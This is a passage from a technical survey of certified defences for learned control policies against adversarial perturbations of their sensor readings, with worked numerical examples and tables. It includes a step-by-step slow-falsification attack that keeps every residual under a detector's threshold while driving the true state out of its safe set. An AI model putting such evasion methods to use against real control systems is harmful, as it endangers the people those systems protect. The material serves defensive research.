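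In one test, a simulated drone had to fly across a road without landing on it. With a perfect monitor, the guard slowed the drone and let it cross only after finding a recovery plan that led to the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing site only after its vision had failed, landed the drone on the road.

The taxiing test used a realistic flight simulator. The researchers trained the camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor with 100 runs and tested it on another 900. The share of missed failures stayed below the calculated limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the permitted risk was only 5 per cent. With a permitted risk of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the guard, it would have left the runway in more than 80 per cent of the runs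 in which the guard intervened.

These are good results for bad weather, but none of the runs included an attacker. A network compressed and reconstructed each image, and the anomaly score measured how badly the reconstruction matched the original. A small deliberate perturbation changes an image much less than heavy rain does, so it might hardly change the score.

### Predicting the current image

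Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, looked for attacks by their effect on the policy's choice of action. A second network predicts the current image from previous images and the actions taken since. The policy then computes action probabilities for both the predicted image and the received one. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the guard raises an alarm and uses the action for the predicted image.

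This resembles the rule that limits the distance between the learned action and the fallback action, but here the fallback is the same policy with a different input, and it has no certificate. The policy may choose a dangerous action even if the prediction is perfect.

They tested the method on five Atari games, training each prediction network on a million images and using attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. When half of the time steps were attacked, the method generally detected successful attacks better than three detectors that examined one image at a time. The difference between the two sets of probabilities remained a useful signal through 200 attacked images in a row, and the policies kept much of their score even when a large share of the steps was attacked. Detection got worse when the prediction network was less accurate, which is a serious limitation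 outside video games.

In this early work, the attacker didn't know about the defence. Lin and colleagues recognised that an attacker who did know could also falsify the earlier images that the network uses to make its prediction. They argued that this would require a longer attack, which would be easier to notice, and that no prediction network they knew of could be made to output an image that fools another network. They didn't test either argument, and the first holds only if a longer attack leaves more evidence.

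### Why slow falsification is hard to detect

Many attack detectors for physical systems work in a similar way. *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xu, Chen and colleagues) describes an ordinary detector that predicts each reading from the previous reading and action, then adds up the differences between predicted and observed readings over a short period. A sudden change in the readings produces a large difference, but a slow one may not, because each prediction starts from a reading that is already false.

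With a small disturbance d added, the earlier one-dimensional system becomes x′ = 1.2x + u + d, where d is between −0.02 and 0.02. The state must stay within 4 of zero, and the fallback applies −0.7 times the reading. A detector has to tolerate differences of up to 0.02, or real disturbances would trigger it.

Suppose there is no real disturbance. The attacker starts with an error of 0.02 in the reading and at each step multiplies the error by 1.2 and adds another 0.02. After k steps the error is

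0.1(1.2ᵏ − 1).

Every reading then differs from the prediction by exactly 0.02, so the detector raises no alarm. The readings settle near 0.04, as they would in a healthy system with a steady disturbance. Meanwhile, the true state reaches about −0.5 after 10 steps and −3.7 after 20, and it passes −4 on the next step.

Adding up the differences over a longer period doesn't help, because a steady real disturbance would give the same total. Predicting from a reading taken before the attack doesn't help either. After 20 steps, that prediction differs from the false reading by 3.73, but real disturbances could have caused the same difference. No detector that uses only this sensor and this model can tell the attack from a real disturbance.

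The method by Lin and colleagues has the same weakness. If an attacker shifts the apparent position of an obstacle a little in each image, the predicted image will contain nearly the same shift as the received one. The policy will choose similar actions for both, so the guard will not detect the attack.

### How long predictions can replace readings

Once an alarm has identified the false sensors, the system can run on predictions for a while. In *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues start from the last state saved before the attack. They run the model forward from there with the actions carried out since, using readings from intact sensors wherever possible. Because of disturbances, this gives a range of possible states. A recovery controller then has to bring the whole range into a target set without letting any part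 of it become unsafe.

The fallback must finish by a recovery deadline, the last step at which the whole range of possible states would still be safe without any recovery action. Zhang and colleagues calculate this deadline by assuming that the ordinary controller is still running, while Xu and colleagues assume that the controller applies no action.

In the one-dimensional system, suppose the last saved state is exact and the alarm comes 8 steps later. The present state, predicted from the saved state and the recorded actions, is 2. After k steps without a true reading, the prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1(1.2ᵏ − 1), the same formula as for the slow attack. At step 8 this is 0.33, so the true state lies between 1.67 and 2.33. Actions are limited to a magnitude of 1, and the target set is all states within 1.5 of zero. The recovery controller applies −1 twice and −0.816 once, which brings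 the predicted state to zero, and then holds it there.

| Steps since the saved state | Largest prediction error | Highest possible state with no action | Highest possible state with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 2.82 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 3.40 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 4.10 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 1.44 | Unsafe | 1.44 |
| 20 | 3.73 | Unsafe | 3.73 |
| 21 | 4.50 | Unsafe | 4.50 |

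Without any action, the state could exceed 4 at step 11, so the deadline is step 10. The recovery controller meets this deadline because the whole range is inside the target set by then. The range stays there until step 15 and remains safe until step 20. If an accurate sensor becomes available by step 20, the fallback can recover from any state in the range. At step 21, the true state may be beyond 4 even though the predicted state is still zero.

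A better model that halved the largest disturbance to 0.01 would extend the 20 steps only to 24, because the error grows by about a fifth at each step. Whether deviations grow or shrink on their own matters more. If they halved at each step, disturbances of up to 0.02 could never add up to an error of more than 0.04, and the system could run on predictions indefinitely.

The timing of the alarm matters too. If it had come at step 11, with no action in the meantime, recovery would already have been uncertain. A more sensitive detector would raise the alarm earlier but also cause more false alarms. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the detector's threshold while the system runs. They set it as high as possible, provided the system would remain recoverable for a chosen number of future steps. The detector thus tolerates smaller differences as the system gets closer to danger.

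Fallbacks that rely on earlier observations periodically recalculate a past state from the recorded readings to keep the range of possible states from growing without limit. The calculation finds the smallest number of false sensors that could explain the data, so it can produce the wrong state if the attacker controls enough sensors to make the true readings look false.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the system has a saved state from before the attack and that a detector correctly identifies the false sensors in time. A slow attack can break both assumptions. In the example, the attacker could drive the system out of its safe set in 21 steps without triggering an alarm, and the system would have saved false states as trustworthy. Going back to a much older state would avoid the false readings, but a prediction over more than 20 steps is too uncertain to guarantee recovery.

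## Fallbacks that are themselves learned

The fallbacks described so far come with proofs because an engineer could check a controller or a plan against a model of the system. For a robot that moves among pedestrians, there may be no simple controller to check, since people's reactions are hard to model. The fallback then has to be a neural network too, or a more cautious way of using the original one. A certificate for such a fallback can bound the network's outputs or the results of whole runs, but it usually doesn't provide a recoverable region.

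### Taking the action with the best guaranteed value

Many learned policies use a network to estimate the value of each available action, meaning the total future reward if the controller takes that action now and then continues as trained. An ordinary policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, which calculates a lower bound on each action's value over all inputs within ε of the reading and takes the action with the highest lower bound. CARRL works on a trained network without changing it and needs no model of the system.

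For each action, neural network verification finds a straight-line function A·s + c that never exceeds the network's value for any input s in the permitted range. The lowest point of this function in the range is

A·y + c − (ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + …),

where y is the reading. Each input can have its own ε, which is zero for a measurement that the attacker can't alter.

Suppose a robot can go straight or turn, and the reading puts a pedestrian 1.1 metres to the side of its path. The true distance may differ from the reading by up to 0.3 metres. The table gives the network's values at three distances in this range.

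| Distance to the side (m) | Value of going straight | Value of turning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 (the reading) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

An ordinary policy goes straight, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. CARRL turns, because its worst-case value is 0.5 for going straight and 0.7 for turning. If the network's value for going straight is 0.9 minus twice the shortfall below 1 metre, which fits the table, CARRL would still go straight for any ε below 0.2.

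CARRL also certifies a limit on how much value its choice can lose compared with the best action for the true state. The loss is at most the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. In the example, exact bounds give 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. CARRL's verification method, a simpler relative of CROWN, would give an upper bound of 1.17 instead of 0.9, so the certified loss would be 0.47.

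CARRL's loose bounds had little effect on which action it chose. Everett and colleagues compared it with a slower method that calculates tighter bounds, and the two chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time for ε below 0.1.

### Results with pedestrians and a balancing pole

In the pedestrian test, a simulated robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, -0.25 for a collision and 0 for taking too long. The attacker could falsify only the pedestrian's measured position.

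As the allowance for error grew, the robot collided less often. The average reward under attack also rose until the allowance reached about 0.1 metres, but dropped sharply above about 0.2 metres. With an allowance of 2 metres and accurate readings, the robot kept moving away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute part of the drop in reward to the network, because very cautious actions can lead the robot into situations unlike its training data, where the network's values are less reliable.

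In the cart-pole test, the policy earned one point for each step the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 200. An attack that changed every measurement by up to 0.075 reduced the average score from 200 to 105, and CARRL, with an allowance of 0.1, restored it to 200. For the pole's angle, 0.075 radians is about 4.3 degrees, nearly 60 times the largest perturbation that Wang, Weng and Daniel certified in their cart-pole test. However, they proved that the pole would never lean by more than 0.7 degrees. CARRL's score is only a test result against one method of attack, in a task that allowed the pole to lean by 12 degrees.

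### A value estimate is not a safety margin

CARRL's lower bound applies only to the network's output, so it doesn't guarantee what happens to the robot. The method assumes that training has produced the correct values, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't quite achieve this. In the example above, suppose there is a wall on the side the robot would turn toward, and the training runs never included one. The network may still output 0.7 for turning at every distance in the range. The lower bound of 0.7 is then correct for the network's output, but that output is the wrong value for turning, and the robot hits the wall.

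If engineers knew the values were wrong by at most α, they could subtract α from every lower bound. The certificate would then apply to the true values, but the actions would keep the same ranking, so the robot would still turn into the wall.

Even a correct value measures average reward rather than safety. With the rewards from the pedestrian test, and ignoring the discount for later rewards, a value of 0.7 could mean that the robot reaches its goal in 76 per cent of attempts and collides in the other 24 per cent. The value is also calculated as if all later readings were accurate, but a real attack may continue.

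GUARDIAN's worst-case scores can prove safety because they come from a model of the system. CARRL has no such model, so it can't prove safety this way.

### Certifying whole runs by adding noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the result of a whole run. At every step, the method adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the reading before the policy receives it. The policy trains with the same noise.

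The attacker has a single budget B for the run. If ‖δₜ‖ is the length of the perturbation at step t, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker can use the whole budget at a few critical moments and choose each perturbation based on everything that has happened so far.

The certificate applies to any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a total reward of at least 100 or an aircraft staying on the runway throughout. If the outcome has a probability of at least p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

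Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table shows what this formula gives.

| Success rate without an attack | Certified at B = σ | Certified at B = 2σ | Certified at B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.97% | 99% | 92% | 67% |

The last row is about the best result that 10,000 test runs can give. Even if none of them fails, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is at least 99.97 per cent.

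Researchers had already certified image classifiers by adding noise, but their proofs don't carry over to a controller. The controller's actions can reveal what noise it received at earlier steps, and an attacker can use this to choose later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues prove that even the worst such attack does no more harm than spending the whole budget on a single input at the first step. They also construct a one-step game in which the attacker does exactly as much harm as this bound allows, so nobody can tighten the bound without assuming more about the task.

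Certificates for separate outcomes combine into a certificate for average reward. In cart-pole, the average score is the sum over all 200 steps of the probability that the pole is still up. If that probability is at least 99 per cent at every step without an attack, then it is at least 90.8 per cent under an attack with B = σ, which guarantees an average score of at least 181.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead certify that no permitted perturbation changes the policy's action at a given step. If this holds at every step, the total reward can't change either. But if it fails at even one step, the total reward is no longer certified. Policy smoothing avoids this problem because it lets individual actions change.

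### Where the reward certificate is useful

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks with 10,000 runs each. In cart-pole and in single rounds of the video game Pong, the smoothed policy's certified average reward was higher than the reward an ordinary policy earned under attack. Under attack, the smoothed policies did much better than their certificates guaranteed. It is unclear whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

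The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. Its formula allows for one perturbation ruining all future rewards, but in Pong losing one point has little effect on the next. To harm every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

The same problem affects any attack that continues at every step. GUARDIAN's runway test allowed a change of 0.021 in each of 128 pixels. Over 200 steps, or 20 seconds, such changes add up to a B of about 3.4. Keeping B to 2σ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7, 80 times the change allowed in a single pixel. Noise that large would probably also hide the runway from the policy. GUARDIAN's guarantee has no time limit, but it requires a model of the aircraft.

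Kumar and colleagues used versions of the video games in which the controls stick at random. Without this randomness, a policy could replay a memorised winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. Like the stored plans described earlier, such a policy would be immune to false observations, but only because nothing unexpected could happen.

### Allowing for aversion to risk

An average can conceal rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, therefore certify the exponential utility of the total reward R,

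(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E is the average over runs and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. For example, a policy that earns 1 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth has an average reward of 0.9. With β = −1 its utility is 0.84, which is less than that of a policy that earns 0.85 every time.

The method considers every distribution of runs within a set statistical distance of the distribution without an attack, and finds the one with the lowest utility. This reduces to a search over two numbers, using rewards recorded without an attack and a margin for sampling error. If the absolute sizes of all perturbations add up to at most ε, the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most

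2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

At ε = σ this is 0.38, so a success rate of 99 per cent could fall to 61 per cent. The formula by Kumar and colleagues guarantees 91 per cent for this type of attack. It applies because the combined length of the perturbations can't exceed the sum of their absolute sizes. For attacks limited by their combined length, Li and colleagues avoid this loss by using a different statistical distance.

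Li and colleagues derive these distances by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They argue that this perturbation affects everything that follows, which is true but doesn't prove that later attacks are no worse. The earlier theorem appears to fill this gap for both kinds of budget, since it covers an attacker who can act at every step. It also bounds the whole distribution of rewards, so it could provide a certificate for exponential utility.

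The experiments used a simulated spacecraft landing, cart-pole and a machine that needs maintenance. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified utilities than policies trained for average reward, especially at large budgets. In the landing task, the certificates for average reward improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

The machine shows why moderate caution helps. It wears out gradually, and the best policy repairs it once the wear reaches a threshold. A repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after it. A risk-averse policy sets a lower threshold, so a machine that needs repair is further above it, which makes a false reading less likely to delay the repair. If the policy is too cautious, the cost of unnecessary repairs outweighs this benefit.

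Some of the budgets were very large compared with the noise. In the landing task, σ was 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1. At a budget of 0.3, the policy smoothing formula turns a success rate of 99.97 per cent into a guarantee of only 0.5 per cent. A better certificate at such budgets may have little practical value.

### Smoothed perception with a robust controller

Sometimes only the perception has to be learned. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) considers a car whose camera network estimates how well the tyres grip the road. A conventional adaptive controller uses this estimate to keep the car in its lane. The camera can detect a slippery road in advance. The controller could also learn the grip from the car's movements, but by then the car may already be skidding.

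The method runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median estimate. If the noise has standard deviation v and the perturbation has a length of at most ε, the median for the attacked image lies between two percentiles of the estimates for the clean one:

Φ(−ε/v) and Φ(ε/v).

For ε = v, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. The method turns them into a range of possible grip values, and the controller has to work for every value in it. Yang and colleagues define working as keeping the car's state and steering within fixed distances of their ideal values. To certify that the car stays in its lane, an engineer would still have to show that these distances are small enough.

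The range must also allow for the network's ordinary error, which is at most β (here an error limit, not an attitude to risk). The theorem gives the range for the clean image and extends it to β on either side of the median if the percentiles don't already reach that far. But during an attack the car has only the perturbed image, and this range may be too narrow.

Suppose the perturbed image gives a median of 0.6 and percentiles of 0.5 and 0.7, with β = 0.1. The stated rule gives a range from 0.5 to 0.7. But the clean image could have had a median of 0.5, and the true grip could be another 0.1 lower, at 0.4. Extending the range by β at both ends, to 0.4 and 0.8, solves the problem.

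The theorem holds for perturbations of any size, because a larger ε only widens the range. But it assumes a controller that works for the whole range, and when the range is very wide, the only safe choice may be to stop the car.

A second version of the method classifies the road and treats some mistakes as harmless. Suppose it is raining, and the network labels 70 per cent of the noisy copies as rain, 20 per cent as snow and 10 per cent as dry. If every mistake counts, the method can certify the label against perturbations up to 0.68v. But mistaking rain for snow only makes the car drive more cautiously. If only "dry" counts as an error, the limit rises to 0.90v.

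In both versions, the attacker alters the camera image used to estimate grip, while the controller still receives correct measurements of the car's position and heading. The certificate therefore covers errors in the grip estimate but not in the measured position or heading.

### A learned detector without a certificate

Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, learn both the guard and the fallback. A detector determines when to switch control from the original policy to an auxiliary policy.

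This defence needs no hand-designed controller, but neither the detector nor the auxiliary policy is certified. Xiong and colleagues tested it with attacks that displaced the physical state instead of falsifying the observation, so their results don't show how well it works against false readings.

### What could serve as the reference

The car controller by Yang and colleagues comes closest to the fallbacks in the earlier sections. A guard could limit how far a learned steering command may differ from the controller's, but the proof would have to treat that difference as an extra disturbance. The guarantee about the car's physical behavior would then hold even if the estimate of grip were false, as long as the position and heading readings were correct.

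A guard could also use CARRL's choice as its reference and accept the learned policy's action if the lower bound on that action's value were close enough to the highest such bound. This would limit the loss of estimated value even if every component received the same false observation. It wouldn't guarantee that either action was safe, so CARRL can't replace a certified fallback. The auxiliary policy by Xiong and colleagues can take over as a precaution, but comparing actions with it gives a guard no guarantee.

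Policy smoothing can certify physical safety, because its formula covers outcomes such as staying in the safe set throughout a run. But the test runs must include the guard. If 10,000 runs show that a smoothed fallback is safe on its own, they don't certify a system in which another policy acts part of the time, or show that the fallback can recover from the state in which it takes over.

The solution is to certify the complete system. Engineers would add noise to each reading once, give the same noisy reading to the learned policy, the guard and the fallback, and count how often the whole system stays safe. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues does not depend on how the components use the noisy reading, so the certificate would hold even if an attack caused all three to err at once. The certificate would give a probability of safety for one run with a limited attack budget, and it would be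 valid only if the test runs matched the system's operating conditions.
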